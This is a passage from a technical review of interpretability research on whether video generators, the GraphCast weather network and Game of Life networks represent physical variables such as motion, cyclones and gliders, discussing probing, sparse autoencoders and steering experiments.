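| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Performance fell much more on both physical tasks than on image classification, so both depend on local comparisons over time. Blocking three time steps reduced the possible-or-impossible judgment almost to chance but left direction mostly readable, while the last row shows nearly the reverse. The network can evidently lose much of one ability and keep part of the other, which fits the view that the two tasks don't rely on a single store of motion variables.

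There is good evidence that these networks lack the compact variables of a game engine, but it doesn't rule out that they calculate with motion variables in a less compact form. The difference matters little for reading a variable, because a linear probe can read from dozens of dimensions as easily as from one, but it matters more for editing the variable, because changing one or two of those dimensions has little effect.

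### A steering result that follows from arithmetic

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that adding a single vector controls the plausibility judgment of a small 12-layer VideoMAE. Alam fitted a linear probe to the sixth layer to classify IntPhys videos, then added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations. The average probability of "impossible" rose from 0.595 to 1.0 at a strength of 5 and fell to about 0 at a strength of −5.

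The judgment in this study is the output of the probe, and the edit was bound to change it. If the probe's weights are *w* and the added vector is *w*/|*w*|, where |*w*| is the length of *w*, the new score is

*w* · (*z* + α*w*/|*w*|) + *b* = *w* · *z* + *b* + α|*w*|.

The probe's score rises by α|*w*| for any activations *z*, whether or not later layers use its direction.

Alam also found that edits at the first six layers changed the probe's judgment while edits at the last six did not. The probe reads the sixth layer, so edits at later layers could not have affected it, and their lack of effect doesn't support Alam's inference that the relevant representation lies in or before the sixth layer. The probe's accuracy was 69.8% at the first layer and 70.1% at the sixth, so this small network had no jump like the one in V-JEPA 2. A more informative experiment would test whether the edit changes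 the pixels that VideoMAE fills in.

### Generators that miss the tipping point

Researchers usually judge video generators by the videos they produce. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential example, trained diffusion networks on simulated two-dimensional mechanics. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026), the study's main result was that larger networks still failed to extend basic mechanics beyond their training data and instead imitated the nearest training example. Similarly, a later study found that a transformer could predict orbits very accurately without extending Newton's law to new tasks.

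Networks newer than those of 2024 fail a simpler test. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of nearly identical first frames that lead to opposite futures. In one pair, a 20-centimetre cube rests near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one frame, so it stays, and 2.9 centimetres past the edge in the other, so it falls. In the closest pairs of another task, a ball's radius is 2.5 millimetres larger or smaller than that of the pipe below it.

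The 300 pairs cover 10 simulated tasks and 15 real-world ones, although many of the real-world frames are edited photographs or synthetic stills. Each of 11 video models received a first frame and a prompt that included both possible outcomes but not what decides between them. Two language models that can process video, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then judged which outcome each generated video showed, without access to the correct answer.

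The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. The other models had lower averages, the lowest being 5.7%, and none solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. Random guessing would score 25%, because solving a pair requires getting both frames right, with a one-in-two chance on each.

A score below chance sounds as if the models were systematically wrong, but the scoring rule explains it. A model that makes the cube fall in both videos is right about half the frames and scores zero on the pair. A video also counts as wrong if it is unclear or if the two judges disagree about it. Adding up the counts that Luo and colleagues give for each model shows how often each of these happened:

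| Result for a pair | Best model, simulated | Best model, real | All 11 models, simulated | All 11 models, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes right | 8 | 47 | 60 | 307 |
| Same outcome in both videos | 100 | 86 | 857 | 912 |
| Outcomes differ but are wrong | 4 | 4 | 42 | 55 |
| Unclear or disputed | 38 | 13 | 691 | 376 |

The models usually fail by showing the same outcome for both frames. When a model showed two clear and different outcomes, they were right in 307 of 362 cases (85%) for real pairs and 60 of 102 (59%) for simulated pairs. The models therefore respond to some real scenes, perhaps because photographs contain familiar cues such as a cup that plainly hangs over an edge. They hardly respond when only the measurement that determines the outcome changes.

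A second test checked whether the models respond to the tipping point or to any change in the picture. Luo and colleagues used four equally spaced frames, two on each side of the boundary, so that only the middle step between frames changes the true outcome. They measured how often the prediction changed on the middle step and subtracted how often it changed on the outer steps. The differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.07, and none was distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, answering in words from the same frames, changed its prediction on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones, a difference of +0.46.

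A third test used 30 frames per scene, ranging from well before the boundary to well past it. The true chance of the event jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, but for the three video models tested, the share of videos showing the event was almost flat, differing by at most 0.06 between the two sides. The pair test had generated only one video per frame, so the models might have been more likely to produce the right outcome but often produced the wrong one by chance. If so, the pooled share in the third test should have risen across the boundary.

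A program-writing agent based on Gemini 4 Argon measured distances in the image and was right for over 99% of the frames in the third test, so the frames do contain the answer. Adding a physics simulation changed its answer in only 4 of 761 cases, which shows that its answers depended mostly on measuring the scene.

Finally, Luo and colleagues stated the correct outcome in the prompt. The best model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, and every other model improved. Only one judge scored these videos, which made the rule slightly easier, but this probably explains little of the gain. On real pairs, the same change raised the best model's original score only from 31.3% to 34.7%. The models can often draw the right event when the prompt describes it, but they fail to infer it from the first frame. Drawing is also a problem, since even the best model failed on about a quarter of the pairs when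 given the outcome.

### Physical information that the videos do not show

Esmati and colleagues argue that video generators contain physical information that doesn't appear in their videos. They rely on earlier work, such as that of Kang and colleagues, for evidence that the videos are faulty, and look for the physical information in the activations of three fairly small generators.

The researchers start with a real video and run the generator's noise removal backward in 100 steps. At each step, they calculate the change the generator would have made and undo it, until the video has turned into noise. Running the generator forward from that noise recovers the video with minor faults. The activations along the way are roughly the ones the network would have computed if it had generated the video.

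Linear probes then classified the videos as possible or impossible. Averaged over all layers and over IntPhys and InfLevel, accuracy was 81.27% for the generator WAN-1.3B and 71.36% for one version of V-JEPA 2. Averaging over layers lowers V-JEPA 2's score because accuracy in the first third of its layers is close to chance. Punzo and colleagues ranked V-JEPA first in a similar comparison, so the order is uncertain. On IntPhys 2, a harder test with realistic scenes and moving cameras, generators and other video networks all scored between about 55% and 68%.

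Probes fitted to the compressed video, before the generator processes it, were right only 50% of the time. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical signal is absent from the input and arises inside the generator. But the result shows only that a linear probe cannot read the signal in the input. The compressed video must contain the information that an object vanished, since the generator has no other record of the event, and the generator puts that information into a form the probe can read.

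The probes also recovered the starting position of simulated balls from the dataset of Kang and colleagues with an R² of at least 0.99, and their starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 to 0.99.

The study's evidence that the generators use this information is weaker. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time during generation and used the probes to judge whether the new video looked less plausible. In two of the three generators, noise in the early layers reduced plausibility the most, although the probes worked best on the middle layers. But noise disrupts everything a layer computes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of disrupting physical variables.

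Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of use in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*. They added noise to simulated videos of rolling balls, collisions and thrown objects, and probed the activations of three larger generators as the networks processed each video. The strength of gravity differed between videos and can't be read from any single frame. A probe could barely estimate it from one time step of the clean compressed video (R² of 0.07 to 0.12), but did much better with the generators' activations at one time step (R² of 0.41 to 0.81), so the networks had gathered information from other times.

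The quantities were easiest to read close to the object. Activations from the 1–2% of positions around it gave better results than either an average over the whole scene or an area of equal size elsewhere. In V-JEPA 2, by contrast, direction was readable across the frame. The generators had no object slots or object labels, yet they stored a ball's speed where the ball was. Speed summarises the movement of many pixels over several frames, so this is evidence of a coarse summary in networks trained on something close to raw video.

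For two of the three generators, the probes also worked on new scenes. Kneifl and colleagues changed the background, the viewpoint or the number of balls, or replaced the ball with a can. After they adjusted only the scale and offset of the probes' readings, the median R² was 0.876 and 0.905 for these two generators, but 0.295 for the third.

They then edited the direction of a rolling ball. They picked starting noise that led each generator to make the ball roll left, and pushed the activations toward "right" during the early, noisy steps. This made the ball roll right more often than a prompt asking for rightward motion, which worked in 30% of cases for one generator and in 4% or less for the other two. Pushing toward "left" never made the ball roll right. The effect appears in the video itself, so this test doesn't have the weakness of Alam's. But it covers only one variable with two values,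 and the researchers could not edit other quantities this way.

### How both findings can hold

Both kinds of study tested one generator, CogVideoX1.5. Kneifl and colleagues decoded speed, direction and gravity from its activations with good accuracy. In the Flip Test, it solved 3 of 150 simulated pairs and 14 of 150 real ones, the lowest average of the 11 models.

These results are compatible because a network's activations can contain information that its output doesn't reflect. The studies also gave the network different inputs. Kneifl and colleagues and Esmati and colleagues both supplied a complete video of the event, with or without added noise, so the network only had to register what happened. The Flip Test supplied the first frame, and the network had to predict what would happen. A network might succeed at the first task and still fail at the second.

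Kneifl and colleagues found that a probe could partly recover a ball's speed after a collision from the activations for the frames before it. These generators process all the frames of a clip together, so the probe may be picking up information from the later frames rather than a forecast.

The way diffusion networks are trained may explain why they are better at recognising events than at predicting them. In training, the network receives a noisy copy of the real video, which contains traces of the outcome. Kneifl and colleagues found that two of their generators could extract motion even when the signal had a ten-thousandth of the noise's power. A network that can detect such faint traces rarely needs to predict the outcome from the first frame during training. When it generates a new video, however, it starts from pure noise, which contains no trace of the outcome. This explanation is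 an inference from the two sets of results, and nobody has tested it directly on the Flip Test's scenes.

The Flip Test also shows a limit of the argument from causal states. Whether a cube's centre of mass lies inside the edge affects what happens next, so a perfect predictor must distinguish the two cases. The generators are far from perfect predictors, and cases so close to the tipping point are probably rare in their training videos. A distinction that matters for prediction may still reduce the training loss too little for a network to learn it.

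Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the physical state of the scene. Their experiments show that the state is visible in the frame and that other systems can use it, but not whether the video model's activations contain it. To test this, a researcher could give a generator only the first frame and starting noise, and fit a probe for the distance between the cube's centre of mass and the edge. If the probe didn't beat good baselines, the network would probably not have extracted the distance in a usable form. If it did, and editing the encoded distance made the cube fall, the problem would be how the network normally uses the variable.

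## Cyclones and sea ice in a network trained on gridded weather

GraphCast learns to predict weather records that have no captions or cyclone labels, unlike a video generator trained with captions that describe objects in the clips. Any cyclone variable inside GraphCast is therefore a coarse summary that formed through low-level prediction without labels or captions. This makes GraphCast one of the closest real counterparts to the imagined predictor that simulates its world only at the lowest level.

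### How GraphCast makes a forecast

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe a weather state as 227 values at each of 1,038,240 grid points. Five of these values belong to the surface, and the other 222 are six quantities, such as wind and humidity, at 37 levels of the atmosphere. The network receives the current state and the state six hours earlier, along with known facts such as the time of year, the incoming sunlight and which points are land. It then works in three stages:

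1. An encoder gathers the grid values onto a mesh of 40,962 points, called nodes, spread evenly over the globe. Each node holds 512 activations.
2. A processor passes messages between linked nodes in 16 rounds, one per layer, much as the water simulator does between particles.
3. A decoder turns the activations back into grid values. These give the change over the next six hours, which the network adds to the current state.

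The mesh starts as a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Splitting every triangle into four, six times over, produces the full set of nodes. GraphCast keeps the links from every stage, which range in length from about 120 km to the roughly 7,000 km between neighbouring corners of the original solid. Information can therefore cross the globe in a few rounds.

The two input states contain 471 million weather values, but the nodes hold 21 million activations, so the processor can't give every grid value its own activation. This compression may lose little information, because neighbouring points usually have similar weather.

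DeepMind trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a record that combines past observations with a physics-based simulation. Training minimized the squared difference between predicted and recorded values, first over one step and later over up to 12 consecutive steps. Lam and colleagues had to run a separate tracking program on the predicted winds and pressures to find cyclones in a forecast.

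They compared GraphCast with HRES, the leading conventional simulation, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs:

| | GraphCast | HRES |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Fitted to 39 years of records | Equations of atmospheric physics |
| Grid | 0.25°, 37 levels | 0.1°, 137 levels |
| Time step | 6 hours | Minutes, with results released hourly at first |
| Time for a 10-day forecast | Under a minute on one chip | About an hour on 11,664 processor cores |

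GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 comparisons. One of its steps replaces dozens of steps in a conventional simulation, and its 16 rounds don't have to correspond to moments in between. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) proposes that such networks are accurate because they learn how small, fast processes affect large ones without simulating the small ones, and so avoid the rapid growth of error that those processes cause. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The physics of AI weather models* that the networks may be solving physical equations, though not the conventional ones. They found that different weather networks represent the atmosphere in similar ways, but the equations remain a hypothesis.

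### Finding the cyclone feature

In December 2025, MacMillan and Ouellette published the first detailed search for weather concepts inside GraphCast. They ran GraphCast on 40 years of ERA5 data and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the eighth layer, about 2.4 billion lists of 512 numbers. They used cyclone labels only after this training, taking them from maps for 2019 to 2021 on which people had outlined cyclones. They then fitted a separate probe to each feature to predict from its activity whether a node lay inside a cyclone.

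Only about one node in 10,000 does, so a probe that always answered "no cyclone" would be right 99.99% of the time. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore used the F1 score, which ignores correct "no" answers:

F1 = 2 × overlap / (nodes flagged + nodes in cyclones).

Suppose a cyclone covers 20 nodes and a feature flags 30, of which 12 are inside the cyclone. Precision, the share of flagged nodes that are inside the cyclone, is 12/30 = 0.40. Recall, the share of the cyclone's nodes that are flagged, is 12/20 = 0.60. F1, which combines the two, is 2 × 12 / (30 + 20) = 0.48.

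The best feature in a dictionary of 4,096 also scored 0.48, while the best single activation scored 0.01. The feature was active in all the major ocean basins where cyclones form and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021.

The contrast with single activations shows that GraphCast encodes cyclones in a combination of activations, but not that training created this encoding. A probe on all 512 activations, or on the raw winds and pressures, would have been a harder baseline. MacMillan and Ouellette's comparison with an untrained GraphCast doesn't show whether training created the encoding either, because they didn't report how well the untrained network's best feature matched cyclones. The main strength of the result is that the autoencoder found the feature without labels. The researchers used labels only to pick it out of the dictionary.

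Results were less clear for other weather patterns. For atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, a single activation reached an F1 of 0.30, not far below the best features. This is probably because they depend strongly on water vapour, which GraphCast receives as input. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Mathai and colleagues found that GraphCast features follow the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persist from layer to layer. For blocking, in which a stationary area of high pressure diverts the weather around it for days, no feature scored above 0.1 in any dictionary that MacMillan and Ouellette trained.

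### Strengthening and weakening a hurricane

To test whether forecasts depend on the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette started a forecast of Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly. They multiplied the feature's activity by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at each of 40 steps, which covered ten days. Larger factors produced stronger winds and a lower central pressure, and smaller factors did the opposite. The storm kept roughly the same path and still died out over land. Only the largest factor produced a storm that grew without limit.

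An edit could make the wind stronger while leaving the pressure unchanged, which would not be a realistic storm. Around the eye of a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure roughly balances two outward effects:

*g* d*Z*/d*r* = *v*²/*r* + *fv*.

Here *v* is the wind speed around the eye, *r* is the distance from the eye, *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude, *g* is gravity, and d*Z*/d*r* is the slope of a surface of equal pressure. At Ida's latitude, *f* is about 0.00007 per second. For a wind of 40 metres per second at 100 km from the eye, the right-hand side is 0.0160 + 0.0028 = 0.0188. For 48 metres per second at the same distance, it is 0.0230 + 0.0034 = 0.0264. A 20% stronger wind therefore requires a slope about 40% steeper.

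MacMillan and Ouellette calculated the wind that each edited pressure field implied and compared it with the wind in the forecast. The two agreed closely for moderate edits. The edited forecasts also largely conserved mass and maintained the balance between gravity and vertical pressure differences.

This is good evidence that the feature affects a storm as a whole. It is weaker evidence that the feature itself encodes the balance between wind and pressure, because GraphCast's eight later layers could restore that balance after an edit. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility.

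### Does the feature only detect rotation?

A cyclone feature might respond to any air that rotates fast enough. A feature that only applied a threshold to this local rotation, which meteorologists call vorticity, would encode little about cyclones.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, compared features from the same dictionary with weather fields. They found that some features are most active where air near the surface rotates strongly, and others where air rises strongly, as it does in the thunderstorms that power a cyclone. The cyclone feature is not in either group.

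In forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening storms, Gu and Last reduced one feature at a time to its usual storm-free level for that place and season. A cyclone's central pressure falls as the storm strengthens. Reducing the rising-air feature shrank the predicted fall by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa), and reducing the rotation feature shrank it by 3.0 hPa. Reducing control features that were active about as often worldwide changed it by less than 0.1 hPa. However, this control is weak because the control features were only about 2% as active as the rising-air features inside the storms, so there was little to remove.

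Gu and Last also doubled the activity of three features from each group during a forecast of Ida. After 48 hours, the cyclone feature was up to 65% more active than in the unedited forecast. Both kinds of edit increased its activity, but stronger storms have more rotation as well as more rising air, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the feature responds to. A more direct test would compare the feature's F1 score with that of a simple vorticity threshold, but none of the GraphCast studies reports that comparison.

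Even a vorticity threshold would coarsely summarize wind values from several grid points, because vorticity depends on how the wind changes from one point to the next. GraphCast therefore groups grid values into larger patterns under either explanation. It is still unclear how well the network distinguishes a tropical cyclone from other rotating air.

The edits could also improve forecasts, since GraphCast tends to underpredict how much such storms strengthen. Tripling the rotation feature's activity above its normal level reduced the pressure error in all seven storms, by a median of 42%. For the rising-air feature, the best edit strength varied widely between storms. When Gu and Last chose the strength for each storm using the other six, the median error rose from 6.4 hPa in the unedited forecasts to 7.4 hPa.

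### Sea ice or the season?

Two of GraphCast's features match the extent of polar sea ice, which could mean that the network tracks a variable missing from its input. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from its effects on the air, but their evidence is only a correlation.

The season could explain much of this match. Ice spreads in winter and retreats in summer, and GraphCast's input includes the time of year, latitude and near-surface air temperature. A feature for cold air over polar seas would follow the ice edge closely without representing ice. Air over ice is usually much colder than air over open water, so a simple function of the input might locate most of the ice. In that case, the feature would not count as learned under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model.

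A better test would use years with unusually little ice for the season and check whether the feature tracks the amount of ice or the time of year. Another test would reduce the feature and check whether the predicted air temperature changes as it would over open water. Until someone runs such tests, the result is evidence of a variable for seasonal polar conditions but only suggests one for ice.

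### A storm spread over several features

The cyclone feature came from a single dictionary, and the autoencoder may have imposed that unit on activations that GraphCast organises differently. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied planetary orbits, examined this with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, at 2,115 six-hourly time steps. They trained five autoencoders on each of GraphCast's 16 layers, changing only the random starting point, and compared every feature with three properties of the storms:

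- For position, they calculated the F1 score between the nodes where a feature was active and the area of strong winds.
- For pressure structure, they measured whether the feature was more active where pressure was further below normal.
- For intensity, they compared the feature's peak activity with the storm's deepest pressure drop, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the main dictionary for the eighth layer, the best feature for position had a median F1 of 0.512, and the next three had 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. That feature also matched the pressure structure well, with a correlation of 0.644. Of the other three, one correlated positively and two negatively.

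Liu and colleagues measured how widely each property was spread across features by calculating an effective number of features, which equals 1 if one feature accounts for the whole match and 10 if ten features share it equally. This number was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity. The overlap between position and pressure structure was concentrated in about four features. The figure for intensity probably exaggerates the spread, because a feature with the same moderate activity in every storm can score fairly well without following intensity.

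Retraining the autoencoder changed how well its best feature matched cyclone position. Across the five dictionaries for the eighth layer, the best F1 for position ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. Its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308, so one dictionary had a clear cyclone feature and another had two that were nearly equal. In one of the five, another of the top four features matched pressure structure better than the best feature for position did.

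This supports part of the objection. GraphCast need not contain a single cyclone unit, and any one feature's score depends partly on chance. But each of the five dictionaries had features that followed cyclones, and a cyclone's position always involved several of them. The information about cyclones is therefore a stable property of GraphCast's activations, although the way it divides into features varies between dictionaries. Liu and colleagues did not edit any features, so their work doesn't show which ones the forecast uses.

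The type of autoencoder also affects which features are found. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, trained two types on a smaller weather network called SONNY. One was a standard design, and the other learned a separate response curve for each feature. For Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, both had a feature centred within 3 degrees of the storm. For the European heatwave of June 2019, the new type had a feature over western Europe, while the standard type's closest match was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. With only one example of each event, this is limited evidence, but it suggests that the choice of autoencoder matters more for finding some weather patterns than others. The autoencoders may therefore be the reason blocking was not found in GraphCast.

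### From the present storm to the future one

GraphCast's features could just describe the weather it receives as input. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the best position feature from each dictionary and compared its activity with both the storm's position at the time of the input and the storm's position six hours later. A cyclone moving at 20 km/h travels 120 km in that time, about the distance between neighbouring nodes.

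Up to the seventh layer, the features matched the storm's present position at least as well as its future position. From the eighth layer on, they matched the future position better, and from the ninth they also matched the future pressure structure better. They showed no clear shift toward future intensity. The later features therefore describe a cyclone GraphCast is predicting, something a threshold applied to the input could not do.

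Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, decoded the whole forecast at each layer of GraphCast. The model's decoder normally takes activations from the last layer, so for each earlier layer they fitted a linear conversion, the same at every node, that made its activations as similar as possible to the final ones. The decoder then turned the converted activations into a weather map.

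The network had a rough forecast before the first round of messages. For most variables, its squared error was 30% to 70% of the error from assuming that the weather stays the same. Each layer then reduced the error further, with early layers adjusting broad patterns and later ones adding detail. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, the typical distance from a high to a low in the adjustments shrank from about 1,500 km to 280 km.

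Two other networks, Microsoft's Aurora and the smaller ArchesWeather, also adjusted large-scale patterns before small ones, though less smoothly. GraphCast's layers thus appear to refine a forecast for one future time instead of moving the weather forward in 16 short steps. Like a probe, the fitted conversion can reveal only what is readable at a layer, and it may compute part of the forecast itself. Still, the result fits the shift in the cyclone features, since a cyclone is small compared with the patterns GraphCast adjusts first.

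### Variables that belong to the mesh

Some of the features MacMillan and Ouellette found in GraphCast don't correspond to weather. These features stay on particular nodes of the mesh, probably because nodes from its coarser stages have more and longer links. The researchers were unsure whether these features help the forecast or are a flaw.

To find features that do not track the weather, Gu and Last rotated the input weather around the globe by five different angles. A feature that represents weather should move with it, but six features stayed on the same nodes every time. Removing one of the six increased the error in the 500 hPa height after 48 hours by 1.5 metres, or 19%, while removing a feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect. Removing several of the other five had a much smaller effect. GraphCast therefore relies on at least one variable that a meteorologist would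 not recognise, alongside those for rotation, rising air and cyclones.

In Aurora, by contrast, Kasteleyn and Lucic found that extreme storms did not form a group that a linear boundary could separate from other weather, and that activations differed mainly by season (*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*). But they first combined the activations across locations. A cyclone covers a tiny part of the globe, so this step could hide a feature like the one in GraphCast, which is active at only a few dozen of 40,962 nodes. Searching Aurora's activations location by location would be a fairer comparison.

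## Networks that learn the exact rule of the Game of Life

GraphCast's activations contain information about cyclones, even though nobody labelled the cyclones. By contrast, a network that predicts the Game of Life by applying its rule to each cell needs no variable for a glider. The rule is simple enough that a person can write such a network by hand and check every case.

### One sum for each cell

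Count each live neighbour as 1 and a live centre cell as 0.5, and add them up. The cell is live at the next step exactly when the sum is at least 2.5 and at most 3.5. There are 18 cases, nine for a dead centre cell and nine for a live one:

| Live neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, dead centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
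| Sum, live centre | 0.5 | 1.5 | **2.5** | **3.5** | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

Only the three sums in bold fall in the range, and they are the only cases in which Conway's rule gives a live cell.

Here are the sums for a glider and the cells around it:

```
step 0      sums                     step 1
. # . .     1.0   1.5   2.0   1.0    . . . .
. . # .     3.0   5.0   3.5   2.0    # . # .
# # # .     1.5   3.5   2.5   2.0    . # # .
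. . . .     2.0   3.0   2.0   1.0    . # . .
```

Five cells have sums between 2.5 and 3.5, and these cells form the glider's next shape. The calculation treats each cell separately and never uses the fact that the live cells form a glider.

### A network with 23 parameters

Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, give a convolutional network that works in nearly this way. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every place on a grid. If *c* is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, and *n* is its number of live neighbours, the first layer computes two numbers for each cell:

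*u* = tanh(*n* + 0.6*c* − 2.4) and *v* = tanh(*n* + 0.4*c* − 3.6).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 when its input is 0. The second layer computes

output = max(0, 2*u* − 2*v* − 1).

As the number of live neighbours grows, *u* rises first and *v* rises later, so the difference between them is large only in a narrow range of counts. For a dead cell with three live neighbours, *u* is 0.54 and *v* is −0.54, which gives an output of 1.15. With four live neighbours, *u* is 0.92 and *v* is 0.38, which gives an output of 0.08. Across all 18 cases, the output is at least 1.06 when the cell should be live and at most 0.08 when it should be dead, so rounding gives the exact rule. The network has 23 parameters: nine weights and a constant for each of *u* and *v*, and two weights and a constant for the output.

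To predict further ahead, a program can round the output and feed it back in as the next board. The network will then move a glider correctly for any number of steps, but no part of it stands for a glider. It computes only *u* and *v* before the output, and both treat all eight neighbours alike. For example, the dead cell in the middle of the glider at step 0 has five live neighbours. Only eight of the 56 ways to arrange five live cells around a dead one are gliders, but *u* and *v* have the same values for all 56.

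Training can also produce a network of this kind. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained a network of logic gates, where training chooses the operation each gate performs on its two inputs. The training data covered only the 512 possible arrangements of a three-by-three block and a single step of the rule. The network learned the rule perfectly, and gliders moved correctly when it was run on larger boards. Of its 3,199 gates, 336 do more than pass a value along. Between steps, the network stores only the board, at one bit per cell, so it has no separate place to record a glider.

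### How often training finds the rule

Miotti and colleagues' network was much larger than the rule requires. Springer and Kenyon (2020) found in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* that the smallest networks that can express the rule rarely learn it. Their smallest one-step network has 25 weights, because it adds a final output layer to a design like the one above, and it uses ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Springer and Kenyon chose weights by hand that implement the rule exactly, then tested whether training would find a solution from random starting weights.

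They trained 64 networks of each size on a million random boards and counted only perfect accuracy as success. To predict *n* steps ahead, they stacked *n* copies of the design, which takes 23*n* + 2 weights in 2*n* + 1 layers. They also tried wider versions with more units in each layer:

| Steps ahead | Success rate of the smallest network | Width needed for more than half to succeed |
|---|---|---|
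| 1 | 4.7% | 3 times the smallest |
| 2 | 0% | 4 times |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 0% | More than 24 times, the widest tested |

Success depended heavily on the starting weights. Springer and Kenyon took the starting weights of a successful network, reversed the sign of one weight and trained the network again. About 20% of these runs failed. When they reversed one sign in the trained network and resumed training, about 90% failed. They relate this to the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that a large network learns well because some small part of it happens to start with suitable weights. A wider network contains more small parts, so it is more likely to have one that starts with suitable weights.

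Later studies show that much of the difficulty came from ReLU and the choice of training boards. With one common training method, Bibin and Dereventsov's smallest network learned the one-step rule in 24% of runs with ReLU and 89% with tanh. Replacing the random boards with a single board they designed raised the tanh figure to 96%. For two steps, they used two separate copies of the tanh network, and the designed board raised the success rate from 15% to 68%. None of their networks learned three or more steps.

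Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, compared ten nonlinear steps in networks of about the smallest size. ReLU failed in all 16 runs. A quadratic function with adjustable coefficients succeeded in all 128 runs of a larger test, with as few as 29 adjustable parameters. The sum from the start of this section suggests why. If *s* is the sum, a cell is live next exactly when

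(*s* − 3)² ≤ 0.25,

so a unit that squares its input already has the right shape. ReLU only rises or stays flat, so a network needs at least two such units that partly cancel. A smooth curve isn't essential, however, because a version of ReLU with an adjustable slope also succeeded in all 128 runs when the later layers' weights stayed fixed.

Larger networks now learn the one-step rule reliably. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) reports that LifeGPT, a 12-layer transformer, predicted the next state of 109 out of 110 test boards without an error. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) required networks to predict eight successive boards of 64 cells with no mistakes. A convolutional network and several transformers, all working one board at a time, succeeded in every test. A diffusion network that generated all eight boards together succeeded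 in 24.9% of tests. A deeper diffusion network improved from 42.2% to 99.9%, with the same weights, when it finished each board before starting the next.

Researchers who have studied the internals of networks like these have mostly looked for the rule rather than for objects. Ahmed and Davis describe earlier work in which William Gilpin trained networks on many rules similar to Life's. Gilpin needed networks with 11 layers for training to succeed consistently, and found that patterns of activation in the layers corresponded closely to how complex each rule was. This is evidence about how networks represent the table of outcomes for a cell and its neighbours, but it doesn't test whether they represent gliders. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) similarly compares the activations of two-layer transformers with a theoretical two-stage method for working out an unfamiliar rule from examples.

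### When a glider variable would save work

Over one step, a variable for a glider saves nothing, because the cell rule is already cheap. Over many steps, the cost of working cell by cell grows quickly. Influence in Life spreads by at most one cell per step in each direction, so the state of a cell 100 steps from now can depend on any cell in a block of 201 by 201, or 40,401 cells. To work it out directly, a program must find the states of 199 by 199 cells after one step, 197 by 197 after two, and so on down to a single cell. That requires

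199² + 197² + … + 3² + 1² = 1,333,300

applications of the rule. If the board contains only a glider, the same forecast takes two additions, because the glider will have the same shape 25 cells away in each direction.

A network could use this shortcut if, for example, every board contained only gliders that stay well apart. A unit can detect one glider shape with a three-by-three block of weights, using +1 for each of the five cells that should be live and −1 for each of the four that should be dead. After the unit subtracts 4, an exact match scores 1 and anything else scores 0 or less. A glider has four shapes in its cycle and four possible headings, so 16 units cover every case. A second layer can then draw each glider's five live cells 25 rows and 25 columns away. Each of the 16 units is a coarse summary, since it is active only where there is a glider of a particular shape and heading.

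| | Stacked copies of the cell rule | Glider detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Layers for 100 steps | 201 | 2 |
| Weights | 2,302 | 240 |
| Boards predicted correctly | All | Only those with well-separated gliders |

The second network fails as soon as a glider hits something. Many researchers think no general method can predict systems like Life faster than running them, so this kind of shortcut can work only for some boards. Training would favor glider variables most if the network had to predict many steps ahead, had too few layers to apply the rule that many times, and was trained on boards where lasting objects were common.

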